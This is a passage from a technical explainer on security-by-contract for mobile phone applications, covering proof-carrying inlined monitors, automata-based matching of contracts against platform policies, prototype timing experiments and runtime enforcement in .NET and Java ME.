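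The proof has to establish that the embedded state *m* equals the ghost state *g* at the start and end of every method and around every call. This is enough to guarantee compliance because *m* can never be ⊥, so *g* cannot be ⊥ either, which means the contract has allowed every event so far.

Dam and Lundblad's example is a contract that forbids an application to send data over the network after it has read from the phone's memory. Here *m* and *g* are both booleans that record whether the application has read anything. Just before a network connection, the ghost monitor leaves *g* alone if it is false and changes it to ⊥ if it is true. For *m* = *g* to hold after this update, two conditions must hold before it:

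- if *g* is false, then *m* = *g*
- if *g* is true, then *m* = ⊥

Because *m* is never ⊥, the second condition can hold only if *g* is false. The embedded monitor ensures this by testing *m* and ending the program if *m* is true. If the program continues, *m* is false, and because *m* and *g* were equal before the test, *g* is false too. If a dishonest developer removed the test, both variables could be true here. The second condition would then require true = ⊥, and the phone would reject the proof.

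Computing weakest preconditions means working backward from what must hold after an instruction to what must hold before it. ConSpec's updates contain no loops, so one backward pass through each inlined block is enough to compute them. The rest of the program needs hardly any analysis. Only one bytecode instruction, `putstatic`, can change the field that holds the monitor's state, so the checker only has to confirm that the application's own code never uses it on that field.

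The phone receives the code, the contract and the proof. It generates its own ghost monitor from the contract, so the developer cannot substitute a more lenient one, and then checks that each annotation follows from its neighbours. It does not have to trust the developer, the inliner or the program that generated the proof, so a developer can use a different inliner, or optimise the inlined code for speed in one place and size in another. The phone must still trust its own checker and the theorem that a valid proof guarantees compliance. Lundblad formalised the proof of that theorem in Coq, a proof assistant.

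Checking a proof takes time polynomial in the size of the program. Because *m* = *g*, the checker can give both variables the same name, and the formulas it compares then simplify to identical ones. The theorem applies to contracts over a "freely generated theory", which roughly means that two expressions are equal only if they are written the same way. Integer addition does not meet this condition, since 2 + 3 equals 5, so the theorem does not strictly cover the chess contract. This would probably matter little in practice, because the two monitors would compute the same sums in the same form.

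Dam and Lundblad tried the framework on the traffic-jam reporter, which is limited to Yahoo's map service, and on a game of Snake that must not send data after reading the phone's memory. A desktop computer with a 1.83 GHz processor did the inlining and generated the proofs, and a Sony Ericsson W810i phone checked them.

| | Traffic reporter | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Security-relevant calls in the code | 4 | 2 |
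| Original size | 428.0 kB | 43.7 kB |
| Added by the monitor | 4.8 kB | 1.1 kB |
| Added by the proof | 20.6 kB | 2.6 kB |
| Time for inlining | 10.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Time to generate the proof | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Time to check the proof on the phone | 98 ms | 117 ms |

Adding the monitor and proof made the traffic reporter 6 percent larger and Snake 8 percent larger. Checking takes about a tenth of a second, which is no burden at installation. But both contracts are very simple, so the results are weak evidence about contracts with many clauses. A proof also can't repair a badly written contract, and it would still be valid if the traffic reporter's contract lacked the slash after the server's name.

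The framework handles only sequential bytecode without reflection, but many phone applications use several threads, for example to keep the screen responsive while they wait for the network. *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java* (Dam, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) found that part of this limitation is fundamental, because the threads have to share the monitor's state. It showed that for any policy outside a class it called "race-free", an inlined monitor either misses violations or interferes with permitted behaviour. For race-free policies, it outlined a form of certification that needs only sequential verification of the inlined code.

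Dam and Lundblad's method also has the drawback that it generates proofs only for programs with an inlined monitor. Alpha would have to add a monitor to Weather to get a proof, even though Weather never breaks its contract. Alice's phone would not have to rewrite the program, but it would have to run the monitor's checks, and avoiding those checks was one of the main benefits of a contract.

### What each option would cost a small developer

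Although the signature means more, certification can still be costly for small companies, as Desmet and colleagues concede. It may even cost more, since the certifier has to compare the code with a contract and sign again after every update because the hash changes. However, Dragoni and colleagues complained that applications took a long time to reach the market because developers had to convince operators that they were harmless. A certified contract might have shortened those negotiations.

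A small company probably lacks the skills for static verification, and it would still need a signature or a proof for the phone to accept the result.

A monitor with a generated proof looks like the best option for such a company. Inlining and proof generation took less than 15 seconds in total for the traffic reporter, and the developer can repeat them for every release without paying anyone, but the application becomes slightly larger and has to run the monitor's checks. This option existed only for Java. The .NET prototype supported signatures, matching and inlining, but not proofs.

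In every case, someone also has to write the contract. *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute* predicted that developers would go on writing code much as before. Desmet and colleagues, however, thought that writing a contract requires detailed knowledge of the application, so a lead developer or technical analyst would usually have to design it and might have to revise it as the program changed. They suggested that operators could publish templates, which would help small companies most.

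Costa, Dragoni and colleagues (2010) later proposed a system that relies less on evidence supplied in advance. The device decides how to run each new application based on the contract provider's credentials. It can enforce its own policy and also monitor whether the application keeps to its declared contract. It then raises or lowers its trust in the provider based on what the application does. Monitoring requires nothing from the developer, but it moves the work back to the phone.

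## Checking a contract against a platform policy

Once a phone has accepted the evidence that *B* ⊆ *C*, it must still check that *C* ⊆ *P*, meaning that the policy automaton accepts every sequence of events that the contract automaton accepts. This relation is called language inclusion. Bielova, Dragoni and colleagues (2009) treat this comparison as a key step and propose several algorithms for it in *Matching in security-by-contract for mobile code*.

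The phone can't compare the sequences one by one, because an automaton with a single loop already accepts infinitely many. It can instead search for one sequence that the contract allows and the policy forbids. If *P*ᶜ is the set of all sequences that the policy forbids, then

*C* ⊆ *P* exactly when *C* ∩ *P*ᶜ = ∅.

Any sequence in the intersection is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the match fail.

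### Turning inclusion into a search

The search needs an automaton for *P*ᶜ, the complement of the policy. To build it, a tool first adds an error state and directs every forbidden event there. The error state has a loop for every event, since nothing an application does later can undo a violation. At this point every state accepts except the error state. The tool then reverses this without changing the transitions, so that only the error state accepts.

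Next, the contract and the complement run side by side. Each state of the combined automaton pairs one state from the contract with one from the complement. It can move to a new pair only on an event that both automata can read. If it can reach a pair that contains the error state, the events along the way form a counterexample. Otherwise, the contract matches the policy.

Suppose a contract allows six text messages per run and the policy allows five. The search goes through the pairs from (0, 0) to (5, 5). The contract then allows a sixth message, which takes the policy to its error state, so the counterexample is six messages in a row. If the contract allows only one message, the search stops at (1, 1) because the contract has no further "send" transition.

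This simple way of building the complement works only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that each event leads from a given state to exactly one next state. For example, a nondeterministic policy might have two transitions for the same connection, one to an ordinary state and one to the error state. The policy allows the connection because an automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state. But the complement also accepts the connection, through the error state. The phone would then treat an allowed connection as forbidden and reject contracts that fit the policy. Correct methods for nondeterministic automata have to track all possible runs at once, which can make the number of states grow exponentially.

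ConSpec rules out this problem, because each event belongs to only one clause and only the first true guard in that clause applies. To carry this order over to an automaton, a tool adds the negations of all earlier guards to each guard. In Desmet and colleagues' 1,000-byte policy, a call to send data then has three possible transitions:

- there is no array (allowed)
- there is an array, and the total is at most 1,000 bytes (allowed)
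- there is an array, and the total is more than 1,000 bytes (error)

Exactly one of these conditions is true for any call. For this reason, the prototype described in *Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) stores the failed guards with each transition.

### Infinitely many web addresses

An ordinary finite automaton for the rule "only connect to addresses starting with https://" would need a separate transition for every such address. ConSpec limits string length, so the number of transitions is finite, but it is still too large to manage. With a limit of 20 characters and only lower-case letters after the prefix, about 99 quadrillion addresses are possible.

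Replacing all these events with two, "secure connection" and "insecure connection", works if the same person writes the contract and the policy. But a developer may list the servers that a program contacts, while the phone's owner cares about the protocol. Neither knows which distinctions the other will make, so the phone has to work out how the two descriptions overlap.

Massacci and Siahaan (2009), in *Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, therefore label each transition with a logical formula, which can stand for any number of events. They define an automaton modulo theory as a tuple (*E*, *T*, Σ, *S*, *s*₀, Δ, *F*):

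- *S* is a finite set of states, *s*₀ is the initial state and *F* is the set of accepting states.
- *E* is a finite set of formulas.
- Σ is the set of symbols that the formulas may use, and the theory *T* fixes what these symbols mean, for example that "+" is addition.
- Δ is the set of transitions, each of which consists of a state, a formula and a next state.

A symbolic run is a path through this automaton, written as states alternating with formulas. For example, the formulas might describe a program opening the address book and then opening a connection whose address starts with "https://". A concrete run replaces each formula with an actual call that makes it true, such as opening the contact list for reading and then connecting to a particular bank's login page. Some call must be able to satisfy each formula in a symbolic run, so the symbolic run always stands for at least one concrete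 run and often for infinitely many.

The variables in these formulas refer only to the current call. A transition with the formula *x* < 3 applies whenever the program calls the method with a value below 3, and the automaton does not store *x* afterwards. Any information needed for later calls, such as the number of bytes sent so far, must be part of the state.

The phone uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to check whether a contract's transition and a policy's transition can apply to the same event. The solver determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Massacci and Siahaan give examples of rules that need different theories. A ban on communication when the battery is below 30 percent needs arithmetic with fractions. A rule that allows JPEG files of up to 500 kB and AVI files of up to 1 MB needs arithmetic with whole numbers. For a rule about protocols,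 the solver can treat `protocol(url)` as an unknown function that always gives the same result for the same address, without parsing the address. Solvers can also combine theories, as for a rule that allows only secure connections and limits the size of downloads.

Massacci and Siahaan use `protocol(url) = "http"` as an abbreviation for "the address starts with http", so every address that starts with "https" satisfies both `protocol(url) = "http"` and `protocol(url) = "https"`. A solver that treats `protocol` as a function will find that no address can satisfy both. The two readings agree if contracts and policies include the colon and slashes in each prefix, as in "http://".

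### Searching for a violation

Building the whole combined automaton first would take too much memory on a phone, so Massacci and Siahaan build it "on the fly", creating each pair of states only when the search reaches it. The search is depth-first, meaning that it follows one path as far as possible before it goes back to try another:

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. Take each transition that leaves the contract's state together with each transition that leaves the policy's state, and run the solver on the two formulas joined by "and".
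3. If no event can satisfy both formulas, discard this combination. Otherwise, go to the next pair of states and, if it is new, repeat step 2 there.
4. If a pair contains the policy's error state, report a policy violation. If no new pairs are left, report a match.

The prototype can skip many solver calls by comparing method names first, since a call to open a file can never be a call to send a message. It also leaves out transitions to the contract's own error state, because the phone has already accepted the evidence that the program keeps its contract.

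Massacci and Siahaan's main example is a contract that rules out all connections after the application has opened the address book. The policy is more generous and allows secure connections afterwards. Each automaton has one state for "before" and one for "after" the application opens the address book, plus an error state. The search needs only seven comparisons:

| States of contract and policy | Contract's transition | Policy's transition | Possible together? | Next states |
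|---|---|---|---|---|
| before, before | connect | connect | yes | before, before |
| before, before | connect | open address book | no | |
| before, before | open address book | connect | no | |
| before, before | open address book | open address book | yes | after, after |
| after, after | open address book | open address book | yes | after, after |
| after, after | open address book | connect securely | no | |
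| after, after | open address book | connect insecurely (error) | no | |

No combination leads to the error state, so the contract matches.

If we swap the two specifications, the match fails. The contract now allows secure connections after the application has opened the address book, while the policy forbids all connections then. When both automata are in the "after" state, the contract has a transition for secure connections and the policy has a transition to its error state for any connection. A secure connection satisfies the formulas on both transitions, so opening the address book and then connecting to any https address is a counterexample. In Massacci and Siahaan's tests, the original pair matched on both a desktop computer and a phone. A contract that allowed plain HTTP connections failed against a policy that required HTTPS.

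The full algorithm can also handle policies that require something to happen, such as a rule that an application must use every permission it requests. Such rules need Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and accept those that pass through accepting states infinitely often. The complement of such a policy can have accepting states other than the error state. When the first search finds a pair with one of these states, a second depth-first search checks whether the pair can lead back to itself. If it can, the application could run forever within its contract without doing what the policy requires, and the algorithm reports an availability violation. ConSpec policies only forbid events, so the error state is the only accepting state of their complements, and the algorithm can report only policy violations for them.

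### Matching the chess game

Counters make matching harder, because the contract and the policy each have their own. The chess game's contract allows network messages of exactly 20 bytes, up to a total of 2,000 bytes per run. Take a policy like the one from Desmet and colleagues, but with a limit of 10,000 bytes:

```
SECURITY STATE
  int total = 0;

BEFORE Socket.Send(byte[] data)
PERFORM
  data == null -> { skip; }
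  total + data.Length <= 10000 -> { skip; }

AFTER int n = Socket.Send(byte[] data)
PERFORM
  true -> { total = total + n; }
```

The contract's counter `bytes` and the policy's counter `total` both start at zero. Whenever `Socket.Send` returns, both automata read the same event and add the same return value *n*. No other event changes either counter, so they are equal in every pair of states that the search can reach. If *b* is their common value and *d* is the length of the next message, the contract allows the call only if

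*d* = 20 and *b* + *d* ≤ 2,000.

The policy forbids it only if

*b* + *d* > 10,000.

No value of *d* satisfies both conditions, so the search never reaches the error state and the contract matches. The policy doesn't mention text messages, so the contract's other rule cannot violate it.

The algorithm doesn't use the fact that the counters are always equal, so it visits the pairs one at a time and finds the same contradiction in each. If every call reports 20 bytes sent, there are 101 pairs, from (0, 0) to (2,000, 2,000). The contract's separate counter for text messages could multiply this number by 102, but Massacci and Siahaan treat a contract as a list of separate rules, which the phone can match one by one.

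If the policy's limit is lowered to 1,000 bytes, the contract allows runs that the policy forbids. When every call sends its full 20 bytes, the *k*-th move brings both counters to 20*k*. The contract allows this up to *k* = 100, but the policy only up to *k* = 50. The counterexample is a run of 50 full moves followed by the call for the 51st, which would bring the total to 1,020 bytes. If the phone then added a monitor for this policy, a 40-move game would finish normally, but a game of more than 50 full moves would end when the player tried to make the 51st.

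The search may report a less realistic counterexample. The contract accepts any return value from `Socket.Send`, so it allows a run in which the first call sends a 20-byte array but reports 981 bytes sent. The second call would then bring the total to 1,001 bytes. No working network library would report sending more bytes than it was given, but the automata don't describe how the library behaves.

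In this case the match would fail either way, but a similar problem can make a harmless contract fail. Suppose the 10,000-byte policy added the length of the array before each call, instead of adding the returned number of bytes sent after it. If every call returned zero, the contract's counter would stay at zero and the contract would allow any number of calls. The policy's counter would reach 10,000 after 500 calls, so the 501st would be a violation. The chess game never makes more than 100 moves, yet its contract would fail to match a limit five times higher than the game needs. Matching numeric limits therefore works best if developers and phone owners count in the same way, which is a good reason to use the contract templates that Desmet and colleagues suggested.

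A successful match also covers only what is counted in the contract and policy. Desmet and colleagues warn that the traffic a method will cause can be very hard to predict, because a single call may involve redirects or a lookup of the server's address. The chess game could therefore match a 10,000-byte policy and still use somewhat more of Alice's data allowance than its messages alone would.

### Comparing step by step

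Simulation checks whether the policy can match the contract one step at a time, rather than looking for a forbidden sequence, so it avoids the complement. Massacci and Siahaan describe it as a game between two players, Contract and Policy, who start in the initial states of their automata. Contract chooses a transition whose formula some event can satisfy. Policy must respond with a transition that covers every event the first one allows, so the contract's formula must imply the policy's formula. If Policy has no such transition, Contract wins. The contract matches the policy if Policy can keep the game going whatever Contract does.

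In the original address-book example, Policy has a response to every move. After the players trade roles, Contract can choose a secure connection in the "after" state, and Policy has no response. The chess contract also passes the check, because a 20-byte message that brings the total to at most 2,000 also keeps it within 10,000.

Without the complement, the phone can use the same policy automaton for matching and monitoring, and the policy can be nondeterministic. In *A Framework for Contract-Policy Matching based on Symbolic Simulations*, Martinelli and Matteucci (2009) developed their own simulation method and implemented it in Java ME for smartphones. Siahaan's *Security-by-Contract using Automata Modulo Theory* (2010) covers both inclusion and simulation and adds an algorithm for optimising policies.

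Every contract that passes simulation also passes inclusion, but a contract can pass inclusion and fail simulation if the policy is nondeterministic, because Policy may have to choose a state too early in the game. Suppose the first connection can lead the policy to either of two states, one that allows only text messages and one that allows only further connections. A contract that allows one connection and then either a text message or a second connection passes inclusion, because the policy allows both sequences. It fails simulation because Policy has to choose a state after the first connection, and Contract can then choose the event that this state forbids. This problem does not arise in ConSpec, because its policies are deterministic.

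The check can still fail with a deterministic policy because of how the policy's author wrote the formulas. In Massacci and Siahaan's example, one automaton has a single transition for "http or https", while the other has two transitions between the same states, one for each protocol. Both allow the same connections. But if the contract has the single transition, neither of the policy's transitions covers it, because "http or https" implies neither "http" nor "https".

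Their remedy is to normalise the automata by merging all transitions from one state to the same next state into a single transition, with the formulas joined by "or". They state a theorem that, for normalised automata, comparing formulas gives the same result as comparing individual calls. But the theorem seems to be false when the policy's transitions lead to different states. For example, the file-and-connection policy lets a program create new files and read existing ones, but keeps track of whether it has read one. Suppose a contract has a single guard for creating or reading files and rules out all connections. The policy permits everything this contract allows, so inclusion accepts it. In the game, however, Contract chooses "create or read", and Policy has no transition that covers both, only one for creating and another for reading. Normalising doesn't merge these two, because they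 lead to different states. The phone would have to split the contract's transition in two instead.

For deterministic policies, the two methods agree as long as each contract transition fits inside one policy transition. When they disagree, simulation has rejected a contract that complies with the policy. The phone then adds a monitor that the application doesn't need, but the false rejection never lets a forbidden event through.

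To find the winner, Massacci and Siahaan adapt an algorithm that Marcin Jurdziński developed for parity games, a class of infinite games on graphs. It builds a graph of all positions and gives each a score of zero, then raises the scores until they stop changing. A position where Policy cannot respond gets an infinite score. Elsewhere, Policy takes the lowest score it can reach and Contract takes the highest. The contract matches the policy if the starting position's final score is finite.

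The table compares the two methods for a contract with *c* states and *t* transitions and a policy with *p* states. The times exclude the solver's work.

| | Inclusion | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a deterministic policy | yes | no |
| Solver's task | Can one event satisfy both formulas? | Does the contract's formula imply the policy's? |
| Time | linear in the size of the combined automaton | at most proportional to *c*²*p*²*t* |
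| Can stop early | yes, at the first counterexample | no, it builds the whole graph first |

The worst-case bound for simulation is higher than necessary for ConSpec. The factor *c*²*p*² arises partly because the algorithm may have to raise each score once for every position where the contract accepts and the policy doesn't. In a ConSpec policy, only the error state is non-accepting, so there are at most *c* such positions instead of *c* × *p*.

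Massacci and Siahaan also prove that inclusion matching can be done in logarithmic space, again not counting the solver. The search described above needs more memory because it keeps a mark for every pair it has visited.

The solver's running time depends on the theory. Solvers can handle combinations of equalities, or of inequalities between fractions, in polynomial time. Limits on bytes and messages require inequalities between whole numbers. Solving these is NP-complete, so the time may grow exponentially in the worst case. This matters little here because each state already fixes the value of the counter, so the formula for the next chess move contains only one unknown, the length of the message. The growing number of states is a bigger problem than the difficulty of solving the formulas.

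### Where matching stops working

Formulas on transitions can stand for infinitely many events, but the number of states must be finite. Two counters with no upper limit would be enough to simulate any computer program, with each event carrying out one step. An algorithm that could always decide whether a contract matches a policy would then also decide whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. ConSpec avoids this problem by bounding its integers and strings.

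Even with these bounds, some policies have far too many states to search. For example, the automaton for the Bluetooth policy needs a separate state for every possible file name, so the on-the-fly search might have to check trillions of pairs. More generally, Massacci and Siahaan acknowledge that a finite set of states may be unable to express a policy that allows only strings the application has used before, if the number of those strings is unlimited. They suggest automata designed for infinite alphabets as a possible solution.

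Matching each contract separately isn't enough to enforce a limit that applies to the whole phone. Aktug and Naliuka list the `Global` scope among the features that matching supports, but they don't explain how it would work. Suppose Alice allows five text messages a day from all applications together. Weather's contract allows it one message a day, so it matches Alice's policy when the phone checks it alone. The contracts of five similar applications would also match, but together the six applications could send six messages a day. To enforce the limit, the phone would have to match the combined contracts of all installed applications and repeat the check whenever Alice installed another one, or else monitor every application that sends messages.

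An application without a contract has nothing to match against the policy, but Massacci and Siahaan suggest that the phone could analyse the program, infer a rough upper bound on its behaviour, and match this bound as if it were a contract. If the bound matched, the phone could skip the monitor. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the analysis takes on the phone, and the reason for shipping contracts with applications was to avoid that work.

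## Running the check on a phone

A phone has to match an application's contract against the policy while its owner waits for the application to install, so the check must be quick even on weak hardware. Massacci and Siahaan tested this with a prototype. Their group at Trento wrote it in Java for a desktop computer, then ported it to .NET for a Windows phone. The prototype searches for an event sequence that the contract allows and the policy forbids, a method called inclusion matching.

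### What runs where

Before the check, a separate tool translates the contract and the policy from ConSpec into program classes that list their states and transitions, and it complements the policy. Massacci and Siahaan reasoned that the phone need not repeat this preparation at every installation, because a policy seldom changes once it is on a device and a contract stays bound to its application. The search itself runs on the phone, because that is where a particular contract is paired with a particular policy.

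In the .NET framework that Desmet and colleagues describe, matching is one of several checks an application can pass. Once an application passes one of them, the phone signs it with the phone's own key. At the next launch the phone finds this signature and starts the application immediately, so the owner waits for matching only once per application. If the owner changed the policy, though, the old signatures would not show that the applications comply with the new one, and the phone would have to check every installed application again.

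### Calling the solver

The prototype checks the logical formulas on the transitions with the solver MathSAT, which it calls through the libraries of NuSMV, a tool for verifying finite-state systems. The matcher sends two formulas as text, and the solver determines whether any event can satisfy both. Parsing this text takes some time, but using text lets developers replace the solver without rewriting the matcher. Massacci and Siahaan expected a commercial product to use one fixed solver and skip the parsing.

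The researchers had planned to compare a single shared solver with a new one for every query. They could not, because the NuSMV library works correctly only if one instance exists at a time, and automatic memory management interfered with creating and discarding instances. With a single shared solver, the matcher has to declare every variable in both automata before its first query, so it cannot add a transition with a new variable during the search. For each query, it adds the constraints, calls the solver and then removes them.

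They could still vary how much work to leave to the solver. The matcher can build its queries in three ways:

- It sends the method names to the solver along with the guards, and the solver finds that two different names contradict each other.
- It compares the names itself and calls the solver only if they agree.
- It also uses the fixed order of the guards to shorten the formula, so that the solver receives only the current guard and not the negations of the earlier ones.

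The first option cannot handle a transition for "any method except these two", which the automata need for events that a rule doesn't mention.

The same formulas also come up repeatedly during the search, so the matcher can either store the answers in its own table or rely on the solver's cache. These two options and the three ways of building formulas give six configurations. Massacci and Siahaan chose the shortest formulas and the matcher's own table.

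### Nine pairs of rules

The desktop had a 3.4 GHz Pentium D processor, and the phone, an HTC P3600, had a 400 MHz processor and 64 MB of RAM. Massacci and Siahaan ran each pair ten times and published the averages below, with the matcher comparing the names and the solver keeping the cache. The state counts include the error states. The push registry, a Java ME feature, lets an incoming connection start an application, and a record store holds an application's data.

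| Contract | Policy | States | Desktop | Phone | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size rule with limits 100 and 512 | Size rule with limits 10 and 1,024 | 2 and 2 | 2.4 s | 4.3 s | yes |
| Receives at most 512 KB | At most 1,024 KB | 2 and 2 | 2.4 s | 4.1 s | yes |
| No use of the push registry | One registered connection at a time | 2 and 3 | 2.4 s | 3.9 s | yes |
| Creates no record stores | No shared record stores | 2 and 2 | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | yes |
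| No connections after opening the address book | Only secure connections after opening it | 3 and 3 | 4.7 s | 4.1 s | yes |
| Allows plain HTTP | HTTPS only | 3 and 3 | 2.8 s | 3.8 s | no |
| Two pairs labelled "hard" | | 3 and 3 | 2.9 s each | 3.8 s each | no |
| No text messages | At most 100 text messages | 2 and 102 | 9.3 s | 11.3 s | yes |

The last pair is artificial. The researchers added it to see what a large automaton would cost.

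Four seconds is bearable during installation but long for such small problems. In the first pair, the search visited two states and six transitions. Checking Dam and Lundblad's proofs, which concern whole programs, took about a tenth of a second on a different phone.

### Where the time goes

A second experiment, on the desktop only, helps explain the delay. Massacci and Siahaan wrote a contract and a policy for each limit of 0, 1, 10 and 100 messages, and matched every contract with every policy. All sixteen answers were correct. The table gives the times in seconds for the same configuration as before, with an asterisk where the match failed.

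| Contract's limit | Policy: 0 | Policy: 1 | Policy: 10 | Policy: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 2.6* | 2.4 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 3.0* | 3.2* | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 8.8* | 8.8* | 9.5* | 15.2 |

If *c* is the contract's limit and *p* the policy's, a simple formula comes within about 5 percent of every entry:

time in seconds ≈ 2.4 + 0.067 × (*c* + *p*)

The constant suggests that about 2.4 seconds went on work unrelated to the size of the automata, probably starting the program and loading the solver. That is nearly all the time it took to check an ordinary rule. Desktop tests of a later prototype support this explanation, because the single-solver restriction forced the researchers to restart the program for every case. A matcher that stayed loaded might check a small rule in a fraction of a second.

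The other part of the formula is odd for a search that should stop early. If a contract allows 100 messages and the policy allows none, the first message is already a counterexample, yet the check took 8.8 seconds. If the contract allows no messages and the policy allows 100, a search that skips the contract's error state has only one pair of states to visit, but the prototype recorded 102 visited states. It may have followed the contract into its error state, or spent most of the time loading the automata. Either way, a better program could probably avoid much of the delay.

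This would also explain why the six configurations, which differ only in how they use the solver, all took between 96.8 and 97.4 seconds for the whole grid. Massacci and Siahaan concluded that the problems were too easy to show a difference between the configurations, and took this as a good sign for phones.

Matching Weather's one-message contract with Alice's five-message policy would take only about four and a half seconds on the phone, an estimate scaled up from the phone's own results. Byte counters would take much longer. The formula gives over a minute on the desktop for a policy with a limit of 1,000, and it underestimates the time for bytes. A message always raises the counter by one, but a network call can raise it by any amount, so a complete automaton for 1,000 bytes would need about half a million transitions.

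The nine pairs avoid this difficulty. The contract that limits received data to 512 KB has only two states, one of them the error state, so it cannot keep a running total. It can only compare each transfer with the limit, so an application could receive any amount of data in small pieces. The experiments therefore include no limit like the one in the chess contract, which adds up bytes over a whole game.

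### The phone against the desktop

The desktop's processor ran at 8.5 times the phone's clock speed, but every pair took less than twice as long on the phone. Replacing a two-state policy with the 102-state one added about seven seconds on both machines, although one would expect the desktop to be several times faster. Massacci and Siahaan don't explain this. The two versions used different languages and operating systems, so the Java version may have been slow. The figures are a poor basis for predicting how fast the check would run on any other phone.

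Massacci and Siahaan also write that every problem took longer on the phone, but in their table the address-book pair averaged 4.7 seconds on the desktop and 4.1 on the phone. The search visited the same number of states and transitions for the push-registry pair, and took 2.4 seconds on the desktop. If nine of the ten address-book runs on the desktop were equally fast, one run of about 25 seconds would raise the average to 4.7. Massacci and Siahaan published no individual times or measure of spread that would confirm this.

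The measurements also give little support to their explanation that failed matches finish sooner because the search stops at the first counterexample. On the phone, the difference was at most half a second. On the desktop, the three failed matches took longer than four of the five ordinary successful ones.

### The simulation prototype

Massacci and Siahaan built a second matcher for the simulation method, in which the policy must match each of the contract's steps. They tested it on a desktop with the same processor but had not yet moved it to a phone.

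Seven of the eight ordinary pairs were tested with both methods; the simulation tests left out the address-book pair. Simulation took 1.9 to 2.1 seconds for each of the seven, and inclusion took 2.4 to 2.9. Over the sixteen message-counter problems, simulation took about 62 seconds in total, about a third less than the 97 seconds for inclusion. The simulation prototype ran in .NET on Windows and the inclusion prototype in Java on Linux, so the choice of method may not explain any of the difference.

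The simulation results are also erratic, so the reported timings are a poor basis for choosing between the two methods. Using the solver's cache, a 100-message contract took 3.7 seconds against a 100-message policy and 9.1 seconds against a one-message policy. The first case should have been slower, because simulation builds the whole graph first, and that case has 10,404 pairs of states while the second has about 300. For the contract without messages and the 100-message policy, Massacci and Siahaan give 4.4, 4.5 and 5.5 seconds in different places for the same configuration. They also credit the matcher's own cache with a saving of almost 10 percent over the grid, but the totals in their table differ by only about 1 percent.

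### From single rules to real contracts

Each test covered a single rule, but a real contract is a list of rules that the phone matches one after another. The five ordinary pairs that matched took 20.4 seconds in total on the phone, or about four seconds per rule. Massacci and Siahaan considered the total wait manageable, but no users took part in the tests. If most of the time per rule is start-up time, a program that loaded the solver once for the whole contract would remove most of the wait. Memory might still be a problem. Massacci and Siahaan stress how scarce it is on a phone, but their tables contain only running times and counts of visited states and transitions.

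The researchers also wrote both the contract and the policy in every pair, so they could use the same methods and units in each. An independent developer who has never seen the policy cannot count on doing that. The five successes and three failures among the ordinary pairs therefore do not show how often real contracts would match. That rate probably matters more to the phone's owner than a few seconds at installation, because an application that fails the match needs a monitor every time it runs.

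## Enforcing the policy when the check fails

An application whose contract does not match the policy, or that has no contract, can still run under a monitor. The S3MS partners built these monitors in three ways. In the .NET version, the phone rewrites the application so that it consults a separate monitor around each security-relevant call. For Java ME, researchers in Pisa built the monitor into the platform and left the applications unchanged. The group at KTH put the whole monitor into the application and proved that the result obeys the policy.

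### Signature, match, rewrite

In the .NET version, the compliance engine handles every application that the phone has not yet approved. It tries a series of modules until one succeeds. Desmet and colleagues implemented three: one checks for a certifier's signature under the key for the phone's policy, another matches the contract with the policy, and the last inlines a monitor.

The policy writer chooses which modules to use, and developers can add new ones, but inlining always comes last. It works on any application and always produces a program that complies, so a module placed after it would never run. Unlike the other modules, it also changes the application's code and slows the application down.

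Each module uses the policy in a different form, so a desktop tool, the Policy Manager, compiles the text into a graph for matching and an executable version for monitoring. It sends both to a protected store on the phone, where applications cannot read them. Desmet and colleagues expected companies and phone operators to do this work, because most owners could not write a policy. Dragoni and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the owner of an HTC P3600 picks one of four policies from a menu. The policies allow a game any connection, a limited number of text messages and megabytes, some use of the mobile data network, or no connection.

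### The path of one call

The .NET inliner inserts a call to the monitor before and after each security-relevant call in the application's bytecode. Desmet and colleagues mention delegates, .NET's function pointers, as one obstacle, because a call through a delegate does not name the method it will run.

Only a thin layer of the monitor, the execution monitor, goes into the application. The policy's logic stays in a separate component, the policy decision point. Suppose HappyBirthday has sent five greetings today and is about to send a sixth, against Alice's limit of five:

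1. The inserted code passes the method and its arguments to the execution monitor, which forwards them to the decision point.
2. The decision point gets the number of messages sent so far from the policy state service.
3. It gets the date from the system information service, to find out whether a new day has begun.
4. It evaluates the guard, finds that the count has reached five, and refuses. The message does not go out.

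If the count had been lower, the decision point would have updated it and let the message through. The second inserted call would then have reported the method's return, in case the policy had an `AFTER` clause.

This arrangement suits Alice's rule because the count is stored outside the application, where it can survive when HappyBirthday closes and several applications can share it. In principle, Alice could lower her limit to four without another rewrite of HappyBirthday, because the number five appears only in the decision point. A policy that covered more methods would require another rewrite.

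### A monitor inside Java ME

Castrucci, Martinelli and colleagues, in *Enhancing Java ME Security Support with Resource Usage Monitoring*, took the opposite approach and changed the source code of Java ME library methods for operations such as opening connections and sending messages. Each changed method calls the decision point at its beginning and end. If the decision point refuses, the method throws a `SecurityException`. If the refusal comes at the beginning, the method also skips its original code.

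If the check is inside the library, it runs no matter how the program calls the method, so nobody has to search the application for calls. But this requires modifying the platform, which only the manufacturer could do on most phones. The researchers used an HTC Universal running Linux and an open-source version of Java ME.

Castrucci and colleagues' monitor can also act between calls. Its decision point has two threads, one that waits for requests from the library and one that periodically tests certain conditions. In one of their policies, an application that has connected to a first website must connect to a second within ten seconds, or the monitor interrupts it. A ConSpec automaton changes state only when a security-relevant event occurs, so it could refuse a late connection but could not stop a program that triggered no further events. Castrucci and colleagues wrote their policies in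 a different language, POLPA, which describes permitted sequences of actions with operators for choice, repetition and parallel execution.

They tested the monitor with a program that opens ten web connections. It took 0.5 percent longer under a policy with one rule and 2.6 percent longer under a policy with ten, arranged so that the monitor had to check all ten to find the one that applied. They describe this as the worst case because nearly everything the test program does is security-relevant. That seems wrong, because a web connection is slow and the check takes up only a small part of the total time. A program that made many fast security-relevant calls would slow down by a larger percentage. Network delays also vary, often by more than 0.5 percent. The figures still show that an owner would not notice the monitor when an application goes online.

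### The chess game under a 1,000-byte limit

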